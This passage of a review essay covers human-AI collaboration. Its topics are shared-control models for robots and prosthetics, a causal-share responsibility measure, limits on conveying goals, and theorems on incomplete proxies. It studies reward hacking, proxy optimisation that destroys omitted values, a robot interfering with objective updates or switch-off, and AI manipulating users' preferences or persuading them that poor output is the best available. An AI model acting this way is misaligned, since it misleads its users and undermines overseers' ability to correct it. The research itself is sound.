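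Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) make a similar argument from economics, aiming to keep human labour valuable. As Kulveit and colleagues describe it, they want randomised trials that vary the inputs to a "centaur production function", a formula for what a person and an AI achieve together. If $f(h, a)$ is the result of person $h$ with AI $a$, a trial might measure $f(h, a_2) - f(h, a_1)$, the effect of giving the same kind of person a better AI. Another might keep the AI fixed and measure the effect of training some of the users. Neither trial requires dividing $f$ into shares, so both would work even in the example of the owner and the boiler.

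One objection is cost. *ChatBench* needed 7,336 conversations for 396 questions and two models, or about nine for each question and model. Conversations with one model don't show how well people would do with its successor, so each new model needs new ones. Kulveit and colleagues suggest sharing test platforms and recruiting participants online. Simulated users would also save money. Training one on part of the *ChatBench* data raised the correlation between its estimates and real pairs' accuracy on new questions by more than 20 points.

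People also vary in skill, so a model might score well because its testers were skilled. Kulveit and colleagues reply that other fields manage this by testing each person under several conditions and using large enough samples. An item response model can also help by estimating each tester's ability and adjusting for it when comparing AIs. This requires many answers from each tester, which adds to the cost.

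Scoring pairs doesn't necessarily discourage replacing the person. An AI that does everything while its user watches may give the pair an excellent score and a large augmentation. Rewarding synergy instead would discourage this, but a developer could raise synergy by making the AI worse when it works alone. Publishing all three scores would make either problem visible.

Di Santi and Florida also suggest testing people without the AI from time to time, to see whether their own ability declines. In their simulations, preventing the decline was not enough to make pairs outperform their better member. Pairs did so only after Di Santi and Florida added a term through which the person's ability improved the joint result. Since they assumed this effect, the simulations can't be used to determine whether it occurs in real pairs.

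### What the person adds as models improve

When a program chooses between a person's answer and an AI's, it can gain only on questions that the person gets right and the AI gets wrong. If the AI's accuracy is $q$, the gain is at most $1 - q$. GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of one set of factual questions correctly, which left at most 1.7 points for people to add, and Xu and colleagues dropped that set from the comparison. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the AI scored 19.3%. People could have added up to 80.7 points, but their majority vote scored 12.5%. These participants came from an online recruitment site, so experts would probably have added more, though stronger models than GPT-5-mini leave less to add.

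The limit applies only to choosing between finished answers. In conversation, a pair may reach an answer that neither member would have found alone, and Riedl and Rosas report gains of this kind. But *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* found, in 1,482 data analysis sessions with simulated collaborators, that adding relevant collaborators could lower performance when the team had no structure for coordinating their contributions.

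People can also know things that the AI cannot find out, such as why a particular client is unhappy. Caplin and colleagues expect workers to complement AI by using this sort of contextual knowledge and handling unusual cases. Xu and colleagues add that a person can judge whether an AI's behaviour matches what people want.

Some tasks have no AI-alone score to use for comparison. For example, nobody can test how well an AI writes the wedding speech someone wants until that person has said something about what they want. If models improve until the person contributes only the goal, this becomes the simpler case in which the AI does all the work.

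## Models of control shared between a person and a machine

Engineers have long built robot arms, aircraft and wheelchairs that a person and a machine control together. Their models of these systems describe which steps the person and the machine each carry out and how the machine turns the person's input into an action, none of which is shown by a score for the pair.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A machine can take over each function to any degree, and the degree can differ between functions. A car's satnav, for example, finds the car's position and works out travel times by itself, proposes a route that the driver may reject, and leaves the steering to the driver.

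In the earlier example of the broken boiler, the owner inspected the boiler and made the repair, while the chatbot diagnosed the fault and chose the remedy. Listing these functions shows where information had to pass between them, though it doesn't divide the credit. The owner had to describe the boiler, and the chatbot had to explain the repair. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can create new demands for coordination.

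Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish supervisory control from shared control. In supervisory control, a person sets high-level goals, monitors the machine and intervenes only if necessary. Asking a coding assistant for an app and checking the result is close to this. In shared control, the person and the machine decide or act jointly, and the system combines their inputs into one final action, as when a car nudges the wheel to help its driver stay in lane. A supervisor usually states the goal, but in shared control the machine often has to infer it from the person's movements.

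### Averaging two commands

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, studied people who control a robot arm from a distance. The controls are imprecise, so the robot tries to predict what the person wants and corrects their input. At each moment it carries out a weighted average:

$$\text{command} = (1-\alpha)\,U + \alpha P$$

- $U$ is the person's input.
- $P$ is what the robot predicts it should do to reach the person's goal.
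- $\alpha$ is the weight on the prediction, between 0 (the person has full control) and 1 (the robot does).

Many older methods fit this formula. If a robot takes over once its hand is close to an object, $\alpha$ jumps from 0 to 1. If the robot constantly pushes the arm away from obstacles, $\alpha$ stays fixed between 0 and 1.

An average of two sensible commands may not be sensible. Suppose a powered wheelchair is heading for a pillar. The person wants to pass on the left and steers at −1, but the machine predicts that they want to pass on the right and steers at +1. With equal weights, the command is

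$$0.5 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times (+1) = 0$$

and the wheelchair goes straight into the pillar. Either command alone would have avoided it.

Dragan and Srinivasa prove that a person can always break such a deadlock by changing their input, unless the machine exactly cancels every input. But breaking the deadlock may not turn the wheelchair the way the person wants. If the person eases off to −0.5, the command becomes +0.25 and the wheelchair turns right, as the machine was steering. If inputs can only range from −1 to +1, and the machine stays at +1 with equal weights, the person cannot make the wheelchair turn left.

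The remedy is to lower $\alpha$ when the prediction is doubtful. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the same two inputs give −0.6, and the wheelchair turns left. Dragan and Srinivasa propose making $\alpha$ depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction. In their experiment, confidence rose as the person's hand approached the predicted object. When the robot headed for the wrong object, people quickly moved against it, which lowered its confidence and gave them back control.

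In that experiment, eight students used their own arm movements to make the robot grasp one of two objects. A timid version of the robot never took full control, while an aggressive version took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. The aggressive version was 19.4 seconds slower on average, but the researchers had made the robot's first prediction wrong in half of the tasks. From this small sample, they roughly estimated that the aggressive version would be faster overall if the robot were wrong less than 16% of the time.

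Some participants followed the aggressive robot's motion without realising they were not in control, and thought the motion matched their intentions very well. So a person's sense of control is poor evidence of how much they contribute. People also moved less precisely when the robot was aggressive, which made their goals harder to predict, so how well someone conveys a goal depends partly on how much help they are getting.

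The weight $\alpha$ doesn't measure the machine's contribution either. If the person and the machine both steer at −1, the command is −1 whatever the weights. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) also reports that the best weight varies between people, and concludes that it should depend on the robot's confidence in the user as well as in itself.

### Acting on probabilities

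The simplest way to predict a goal is to pick the object nearest to the person's hand. Dragan and Srinivasa got better predictions by also considering where the hand had started. For each possible goal, their method calculates how much of a detour the movement so far would be. If all goals are equally likely at the start, then

$$P(G \mid \text{movement}) \propto e^{-\left[C(S \to U) + C^*(U \to G) - C^*(S \to G)\right]}$$

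where $S$ is the starting point, $U$ is the current position, $C$ is the cost of the path taken, and $C^*$ is the cost of the cheapest path. The expression in square brackets is the cost of the detour.

For instance, suppose the cost is distance and a hand has moved 3 units in a straight line. A cup is now 3 units from the hand and 4 from where the hand started, so reaching it this way means a detour of $3 + 3 - 4 = 2$. A bottle is 5 units from the hand and 7.5 from where it started, so the detour is only $3 + 5 - 7.5 = 0.5$. The probabilities of the cup and the bottle are in the ratio $e^{-2}$ to $e^{-0.5}$, which gives the bottle an 82% chance of being the target even though the cup is nearer.

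The method assumes that people move fairly efficiently towards what they want. Some participants moved the robot one joint at a time to make the task manageable, so their movements didn't fit this assumption. The method also has trouble when one object lies on the way to another, because the early part of the movement is the same for both.

Many systems help only once they have settled on one goal. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, instead had the robot keep a probability for every goal, update the probabilities after each input, and choose the action with the lowest expected cost:

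$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_g b(g)\, C_g(a)$$

Here $b(g)$ is the current probability that the person wants goal $g$, and $C_g(a)$ is the expected cost of finishing the task if the robot takes action $a$ and the goal is $g$. The robot uses the person's input as evidence about the goal instead of averaging it with its own command.

Suppose a person wants one of two cups on a shelf. The table gives the seconds needed to finish after each possible first move.

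| First move | Wants left cup | Wants right cup | Expected, 50% left | Expected, 90% left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the left cup | 4 | 10 | 7 | 4.6 |
| Towards the right cup | 10 | 4 | 7 | 9.4 |
| Straight towards the shelf | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the robot has no information about which cup the person wants, it can still help by moving towards the shelf. It turns towards the left cup once the probability that the person wants that cup exceeds five in six. The same reasoning keeps the wheelchair away from the pillar. Hitting the pillar is a bad outcome whichever side the person wants, so the machine would pick a side.

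An exact solution would have to account for everything the robot might learn later, which is too much to compute. Hindsight optimisation simplifies the problem by evaluating each action as if the robot were about to learn the true goal. It therefore gives no value to actions that only yield information, such as asking a question.

In a user study, Javdani and colleagues compared this method with predicting a single goal and blending. People finished faster and with less input using this method, but they disagreed about which system was better and described a trade-off between speed and keeping control. Johnston's definition of effectiveness covers only what people can do and how fast, so users who want to steer more themselves could still reject a system that is more effective by that definition.

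### A goal that only the person knows

In the models so far, the machine interprets a person who simply gets on with the task. But people who know that a machine is watching may act differently to help it understand. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled this as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward

$$R(s, a^{\mathbf{H}}, a^{\mathbf{R}}; \theta)$$

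which depends on the state of the world $s$, the person's action $a^{\mathbf{H}}$, the robot's action $a^{\mathbf{R}}$, and a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the person wants. Only the person knows $\theta$. The robot starts with probabilities over its possible values and learns from what the person does.

The robot's goal throughout is to maximise the person's reward, not to copy their desires. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should get them coffee, not want coffee for itself. Any misalignment therefore comes from not knowing $\theta$, and the model excludes an AI that understands what its user wants but pursues something else.

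In one example, the person and the robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$. The person goes first and can make two items, in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the person likes staples slightly more. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot, which begins with all values of $\theta$ equally likely, would conclude only that $\theta$ is below 0.5. Its average estimate would be 0.25, and it would make 90 staples. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each.

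| Person makes | Robot makes | Value of person's items | Value of robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 1.02 | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 1.00 | 50 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 on their own items to gain 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554).

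The robot can make the same things in both rows of the example, so its ability hasn't changed. When the person makes two staples, imperfect communication leaves the robot's output worth 4.1 less than the best it could make for them. This difference is the steerability gap. Making one of each instead gives up 0.02 in value and closes the gap. Two staples is still the best choice for anyone working alone, so a person who makes them isn't being careless.

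Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this in simulations with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The robot watched a demonstration on a grid and then moved around the grid by itself. An "expert" demonstration went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, while an instructive one also visited other valuable areas. The robot did significantly better after the instructive demonstration. However, the demonstrations came from an algorithm, so the result doesn't show whether people would teach well.

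The best joint strategy also requires the person and the robot to coordinate as if someone had programmed both, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". A real person has to guess how the robot will interpret their behaviour. Participants in a study by Vafa and colleagues got little better at reproducing an image over five attempts, which suggests that such guessing can be hard to learn.

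*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve the game, one that also doesn't require assuming the person is perfectly rational. In the paper's larger simulated problems, the person taught the robot, and the robot interpreted the person's actions as teaching.

| Model | How the machine uses the person's input | What it assumes about the person |
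|---|---|---|
| Blended control | As part of the command | Their input is roughly what they want, so correcting it is enough |
| Shared autonomy | As evidence about the goal | They want one of a known set of goals and move towards it fairly efficiently |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | As evidence, and possibly as deliberate teaching | They know exactly what they want, and act with the robot's interpretation in mind |

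### Language models as the machine

Recent experiments with language models are relevant to these ideas, although most did not test them directly. When Laban and Hayashi gave models an instruction in pieces, the models often answered before receiving all the information, as if the goal were already certain.

An assistant should ask what the user wants when asking would take less time than guessing would waste on average. Suppose someone asks a coding assistant for a TODO app without naming a programming language, and two languages are equally likely. If an app in the wrong language wastes ten minutes and a question takes one minute, guessing wastes five minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. It should guess only if it is more than 90% sure of the language. A robot that used hindsight optimisation would never ask, because it would act as if it were about to learn the answer anyway.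 This hardly matters for a robot arm, whose user gives it new evidence by constantly moving, but it matters much more for a chatbot, which may get no further evidence until it has given an answer.

Wen and colleagues' 2026 image system asks people questions. Its better results support combining questions with keeping probabilities, although some of the improvement may come from letting people answer by choosing pictures.

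The 2025 phone-support test by Barres and colleagues uses the same family of mathematical models as the game with paperclips and staples. In the paperclip game, the robot is uncertain only about $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best joint strategy then depends only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about $\theta$, which makes it far easier to compute. In the phone-support test, by contrast, the agent and the customer each see things that the other can't. An agent can know exactly what the customer wants and still fail because it doesn't know that the phone is in airplane mode, so failures on this test don't measure how well language models infer goals.

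### When both sides learn

Users of artificial limbs often have to develop a way of communicating with the device from scratch, unlike the person and the robot in these models. *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents* (Pilarski, Sutton and colleagues, 2017) uses the term communicative capital for the communication resources that a person and a machine build up by interacting. Building them up takes effort at first but makes later communication more efficient. Similarly, two people who stop a conversation to define a word lose time, but can then say more in fewer words.

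Many powered prosthetic arms respond to electrical signals from the user's remaining muscles. In the conventional kind, each signal always has the same effect, so only the user can learn. For instance, they might learn to judge what the arm is doing from the sound of its motors.

Other prosthetic arms use pattern recognition to learn from their users. The user repeats a muscle pattern for each movement, and the arm learns to associate that pattern with the movement. Users also get better at producing clear patterns, partly because they know the arm is learning from them.

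When a robotic arm has more joints than the user can control at once, the user has to keep switching between them. With adaptive switching, the arm learns to predict which joint the user will want next, which reduces the number of manual switches and the time a task takes. In experiments where the arm switched by itself, some users began to move the next joint before they heard the sound that announced the switch. People who understood the learning system better tended to act in ways that helped it learn.

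Pilarski and colleagues distinguish a pair's maximum capacity, the best performance it could achieve, from its realised capacity, what it achieves now. The shortfall resembles the steerability gap but applies to the pair. Communicative capital closes the shortfall, and because it depends on both members, it can't be clearly assigned to either. Someone who replaces a trained prosthetic arm with a new one keeps what they learned about such arms in general but loses the old arm's predictions about them. A new user of the trained arm would have its predictions, but they would be about the previous user.

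An experiment could measure how much performance depends on the particular pairing of person and arm by having experienced users swap arms. If Ana and Ben each do worse with the other's trained arm than with their own, and general differences between the arms don't fully explain the drop, then some of their performance depends on the pairing.

Pilarski and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing. They expect a pair to achieve most when the prosthetic arm has goals of its own and each side treats the other as having goals. The examples of arms that learn support adaptation well, but there is much less evidence for giving the arm goals. The idea also extends beyond prosthetics. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), also a conceptual proposal, describes people and language models as learning from each other and suggests that some pairs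 may become tightly coupled while remaining distinct agents. An ordinary chatbot's underlying model doesn't change during a conversation, so what it learns about a user has to be in the conversation or in saved notes.

### How much of the outcome the machine determines

Douer and Meyer offer a number for the person's contribution. They compare the uncertainty about what the combined system will do with the uncertainty that remains once you know the machine's outputs. Their name for the result is comparative human responsibility, but "causal share" avoids the suggestion of blame:

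$$\text{causal share} = \frac{H(Z \mid M)}{H(Z)}$$

- $Z$ is the action that the combined system takes.
- $M$ is everything the machine outputs, including its analysis and its recommendation.
- $H(Z)$ is the entropy of $Z$, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0.
- $H(Z \mid M)$ is the average uncertainty about $Z$ that remains when you know $M$.

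The share is 0 if the machine's outputs completely determine the action and 1 if they give no information about it. The formula assigns all remaining uncertainty to the person, so it assumes there is no other source of randomness, such as a faulty switch.

Suppose a machine recommends A or B equally often, and a person makes the final choice. They follow the recommendation 90% of the time, whichever it is. The system then also chooses A and B equally often, so $H(Z) = 1$, and

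$$H(Z \mid M) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$$

The person's causal share is 0.47, although they departed from the recommendation only one time in ten, because even occasional departures make the outcome much harder to predict. The share is therefore not the percentage of decisions the person made.

| How often the person follows the recommendation | Causal share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
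| 99% | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 0% | 0 |

The last row describes someone who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends. The formula gives them no share, even though they reverse every decision, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the outcome.

Douer and Meyer developed the measure with autonomous weapons in mind. They found that the human share is often low even when people perform major functions, including making the final decision. In the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues, a person may be fully in charge of choosing and still have almost no influence on what is chosen.

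A high causal share isn't necessarily good. Someone who ignores the machine and tosses a coin gets the maximum share of 1 but contributes nothing useful. Someone who never looks at the machine but always reaches the same answers gets 0, because the formula can't distinguish them from someone who simply obeys it.

Two people with the same share can also perform very differently. Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time, and equally often for A and B. One person ignores it and always finds the right answer, so their choice matches the recommendation 90% of the time. Another follows the machine but departs from it at random in 10% of cases. Both have a share of 0.47, but the second person is right in only $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of cases. The measure doesn't depend on the person's aims either, so a saboteur who departed from the recommendation just as often, and just as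 unpredictably, would also get 0.47.

The formula's shares for the person and the machine needn't add up to 1, so they aren't shares in the ordinary sense. In the earlier example of the hallway light, knowing the machine's switch doesn't help you predict the light, so the person's share is 1. By the same reasoning, the machine's share is also 1. If instead a person makes the final choice and always follows the machine's recommendation, both shares are 0, because either the recommendation or the choice alone is enough to predict the outcome. In Riedl and Rosas's terms, the person's share includes the synergistic information but not the redundant information.

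It also assumes that behaviour stays the same over time. Suppose someone follows every recommendation in the first month and 80% of them in the second. Their shares for the two months are 0 and 0.72, which average 0.36. If an analyst pools the months, the person seems to follow 90% of recommendations, which gives a share of 0.47. A user and an artificial arm that are learning about each other would keep changing in this way. Douer and Meyer acknowledge this and advise caution with systems that change or that nobody can observe for long enough. Most work with chatbots has the second problem, because a conversation that produces a single essay doesn't show how likely other essays were.

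Researchers could fix one of the measure's faults by secretly replacing some recommendations with random ones. An obedient person would follow those too, while someone who worked independently would still give the right answers. On those trials, the obedient person's share would stay at 0, and the independent person's would rise to 1. The replacements would have to be rare, because people who noticed a run of bad advice would stop following it.

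## Limits on getting goals across

Even a machine that interprets its user perfectly can't recover information the user never supplied. Counting the possible messages shows how much this limits the machine.

### Counting messages

Suppose a person has one of $N$ goals, all equally likely as far as the AI knows, and sends it a message of $k$ bits. Only $2^k$ different messages have that length. The AI makes one guess for each message, so it can be right about at most $2^k$ goals:

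$$P(\text{right goal}) \le \frac{2^k}{N}$$

If a person has 1,000 equally likely goals and can send the AI 6 bits, the AI can identify the right goal at most 64 times in 1,000, or 6.4% of the time. A seventh bit doubles this limit to 12.8%, and identifying the goal with certainty takes ten bits. A more intelligent AI has the same limit, because it can't distinguish between two goals that produce the same message. Guessing at random doesn't raise the limit either.

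Shared context raises the limit by ruling out goals before the message arrives. If knowing the user's job leaves the AI with only 100 of the 1,000 possible goals, the same 6 bits allow a success rate of up to 64%. Context can also make some goals more likely than others. The limit is then the combined probability of the $2^k$ most likely goals, so if the 64 most common goals cover 90% of requests, 6 bits allow a success rate of up to 90%. To reach these rates, the person and the AI must agree on which message stands for which goal.

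Follow-up questions help because the answers add to the message. After a 6-bit request, four yes-or-no answers bring the total to 10 bits, enough to pick out any of the 1,000 goals, though an answer the AI could have predicted adds almost nothing. The person could have sent all 10 bits at the start, but people often don't know which details the AI is missing until it asks a good question.

The limit also assumes that each result satisfies only one goal. If each satisfied ten of the 1,000 goals, a 6-bit message could lead to success up to 64% of the time.

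Message length rarely limits how well people can communicate their goals to chatbots. If each character carried just one bit, 100 characters could distinguish $2^{100}$ goals, or about $10^{30}$. The losses that researchers have measured in conversations with chatbots must therefore come mostly from how people and models use their messages. The amount of information a message can carry matters more for a thumbs-up button, which sends one bit, or a prosthetic arm that receives a few muscle signals. It also matters when the goal is very complicated. Nobody could write down everything they value about the world, so an objective meant to cover all of it will leave something out.

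### Leaving something out of the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such an omission is harmful. In their model, a robot changes the world on a person's behalf:

- The person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. Their utility $U$ depends on all of them.
- The robot's objective, called the proxy, depends on only $J$ of the attributes, where $J < L$.
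- The attributes compete for limited resources, so raising one eventually means lowering another.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.
- The robot changes the world gradually and continues until the proxy is as high as it can get. It has no concern for anything else.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

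Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1, that diversity and well-being start at 7, and that none of them can fall below 0. The system could then follow this path:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the system is useful, because revenue and engagement are low and easy to raise. After the midpoint, the proxy continues to rise, but the harm each further gain does to diversity and well-being outweighs its benefit. The designers end up worse off than before they switched the system on.

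The omitted attributes fall to their floors because the system can raise its proxy score by moving resources away from them. If diversity were still above its floor, for example, the system could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor.

That need not be a disaster. In the example, the loss stops at 14.14 because no attribute can fall below 0. Their main theorem gives the conditions for a loss of any size. For any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to that level or below it if an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. This holds for every proxy that omits an attribute and for every method of optimisation.

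The theorem requires that, for every level of utility $u$, the set of states that are both possible and at least as good as $u$ is compact. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. The condition is also necessary, so when it fails, the robot can pursue at least one incomplete proxy without this guaranteed loss. A common reason it holds is diminishing returns, where an attribute becomes less valuable, or harder to increase, as there is more of it.

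### Where the theorem may not apply

Many requests to an AI don't meet these conditions. Someone who asks for a soup recipe may forget to mention that they dislike coriander, but that omission can't lead to an unlimited loss. The AI also stops after one recipe. In the recommendation example, a system that stopped at the midpoint would have done only good.

Leaving a value out of a prompt is also different from leaving it out of an objective. The robot in the theorem is connected to the person's values only through its proxy. A language model has learned from a great deal of human writing, so it may avoid poisonous ingredients even if nobody mentioned them. The theorem applies to values missing from what the AI is actually optimising.

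However, including every value in a proxy isn't enough to avoid harm. The philosopher Neth objected that the original model covers only proxies that omit attributes, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. A proxy might include everything a person values but simplify how the values combine. Cross and colleagues studied proxies that include every attribute but weight them differently than the person does.

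Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant's AI that cares about the number of meals it serves and about customer satisfaction, as its owners do. Some objectives that increase with both are still highest when the AI serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero. More generally, they prove that if people would hate at least one of the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some proxy that increases with every attribute leads to a state they would hate. They show only that such proxies exist, and don't estimate how likely training is to produce one.

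An objective can also go wrong by rewarding a means to the goal as if it were valuable in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that gets a large reward for reaching its real goal but then has to wait a long time before it can earn anything else. Suppose the reward is 100 and the wait is 1,000 steps, so reaching the goal earns about 0.1 per step. If the designers mistakenly give 5 points per step for staying at a stage on the way to the goal, the agent will stay there and never reach the goal.

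*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that a narrow objective used as a proxy for the true one usually isn't harmless. The paper defines a proxy as unhackable if doing better on it can never mean doing worse by the true objective. When an agent may choose any policy, including one that acts partly at random, this is possible only if the proxy or the true objective gives all outcomes the same value. But the standard is very strict, because a proxy fails it if even one change in policy improves the proxy score and hurts the true objective. A hackable proxy may still work well for an agent that never finds such a change.

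### Updating the objective

One of two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute that the proxy omits. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy matches how the person values the included attributes. This is difficult because the robot has to leave unchanged many things that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is for the person to check the state of the world at regular intervals, and then give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. This isn't enough if nothing limits what the robot can do between checks. It might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny increase in revenue before the person next looks. In the worst case, the person can do no better than switch the robot off immediately.

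Updating does work if the robot is never wasteful, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only as far as it needs to in order to raise the proxy. The person should then choose the attributes for which additional resources would currently do the most good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this by sensitivity:

$$\text{sensitivity of attribute } i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

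Here $s_i$ is the level of the attribute and $C$ measures resource use, so sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on the attribute. In the recommendation example it is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start, it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement but about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the person should put revenue and engagement in the proxy. At the midpoint, all four sensitivities are 0.1 and utility is 20, the highest the resources allow, so the person should switch the system off.

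The guarantee of improvement also requires the robot to change the world slowly enough for the person to respond, and not to interfere with the updates. Updating the proxy may not lead to the best possible state on its own. It does if the robot is also banned from changing omitted attributes and each new proxy covers the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, so that the robot trades one against the other.

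In practice, the person also has to know how the omitted attributes are changing. The designers left out well-being because it was hard to measure, and if they can't tell that it is falling, they won't know when to intervene.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a related argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model to predict which outputs people prefer, then train a language model to score highly on those predictions. The language model comes to produce outputs unlike those the reward model learned from, which makes the predictions outdated. Retraining the reward model updates the objective, but the system optimises a fixed objective between retrainings.

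### How much communication agreement takes

An AI may have to learn many objectives, often from people who disagree with one another. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how the amount of communication needed for agreement grows in this setting. There are $M$ objectives and $n$ participants, who may be people or AI systems. For each objective, the world is in one of $D$ states, and a function gives each state a value between 0 and 1. The participants have different initial beliefs and private information about the state. They exchange messages until, for every objective, the values that any two of them expect differ by at most $\varepsilon$, with a probability greater than $1-\delta$.

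In the worst case, every method of communication needs at least on the order of

$$M n^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. "On the order of" means that the formula leaves out a constant factor, so it shows how fast the requirement grows but not how many bits a particular conversation takes. Going from one objective to ten multiplies the bound by ten. Going from two participants to twenty multiplies it by 100, because every pair has to agree. Precision is cheap by comparison, since reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles the bound.

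This lower bound applies even to perfectly rational participants with unlimited computing power. But because it is a worst-case result, it shows only that some objectives and initial beliefs require this much communication. Many real disagreements may be much easier to resolve. The bound grows only in proportion to the number of objectives, but Nayebi warns that it becomes exponential when that number is itself exponentially large, and recommends agreeing on a small set of values instead of trying to encode all of them.

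Nayebi also proves an upper bound. Ideal participants can reach agreement within on the order of

$$M n^2 D + \frac{M^3 n^7}{\varepsilon^2 \delta^2}$$

messages. The first term is the cost of getting from different initial beliefs to common ones. If the participants start with common beliefs, this term disappears, and the bound no longer depends on how many states the world could be in. Shared context therefore helps here too, as it did with the counting limit. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the earlier model in which a robot learns what a person wants, assumes common initial beliefs, so it leaves this cost out.

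The guarantees become extremely weak for real people and AI systems, because their computing power is limited. For two such participants who have one objective, start with the same beliefs and need to agree only very loosely, Nayebi's upper bound on the number of basic operations has about 19 trillion digits. This bound applies to one procedure, which requires the participants to be hard to distinguish from ideal reasoners, so it doesn't show that a person and an AI need anywhere near that many operations.

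Procedures of this type also have a lower bound on the number of samples they need. Two participants whose beliefs differ only slightly may have to draw a huge number of samples to discover the difference. If they differ about something with a probability of one in a million, they need on the order of a million samples, so this kind of checking tends to miss rare dangers.

Cross and colleagues similarly show that an AI can pass a test of its values before it is used and still rate the worst outcome highest. In their example, a railway junction has two switches and therefore four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. An AI can value the other three settings exactly as people do and still rate the crash highest. If the world varies continuously, then for any test, however strict, there is an objective that passes it but is highest at the state people like least. That objective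 only has to differ from theirs in a small region that the test hardly ever samples. Again, this proves only that such objectives exist, and Cross and colleagues expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

The participants agree in Nayebi's sense once their expectations are close, whether the AI has moved towards the person or the person towards the AI. The proofs assume that everyone reports honestly and updates rationally. Without those assumptions, an AI could reach agreement by persuading the person.

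### When the interaction changes the goal

The results so far describe how well an AI can learn a person's goal when that goal is fixed. But talking to an AI can change what someone wants. Carroll and colleagues study this problem under the name "influenceable reward functions."

Suppose someone uses an AI to choose music and likes jazz much more than pop. The AI can keep playing jazz, or it can gradually get them used to pop until they like it more than they once liked jazz.

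| Whose tastes judge the result | AI plays jazz | AI changes their tastes to pop |
|---|---|---|
| The listener's original tastes | 8 | 4 |
| The listener's tastes at the end | 8 | 10 |

An AI that aims for the highest final rating will change the listener's tastes, while one that goes by the original tastes will keep playing jazz. Both have exact information about what the listener wants at every moment, so better communication wouldn't settle which AI is right.

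Always siding with the original person could block good changes. Someone may start a statistics course only to pass an exam and come to love the subject, and few people would want a tutor to prevent that. Allowing only changes that both the earlier and the later person approve of would rule out the change to pop, but also many changes for the better, such as persuading a reluctant smoker to quit. Telling the AI not to influence people at all isn't practical, because any useful answer may change what someone wants to do next.

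Judging a change in someone's goals by how it came about seems more promising. Learning a relevant fact is usually a good reason to change a goal, while hearing the same song 50 times is a poor one. But an AI would then need to tell good influences from bad ones, and people disagree about that too. It is also hard to observe whether someone has discovered a preference or acquired one. People who realised what they wanted while answering an image system's questions may have done either, and their final choice could be the same in both cases.

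An AI's influence on people can also distort measures of how well they control it. The biologist in the earlier example got a drawing that scored 5, but the model could have made one that scored 8. If the AI persuaded the biologist that the drawing deserved an 8 and was the best available, the measured steerability gap would fall from 3 to 0 without any change to the drawing. In an experiment, the researcher can prevent this by inducing the goal, which holds the target fixed.

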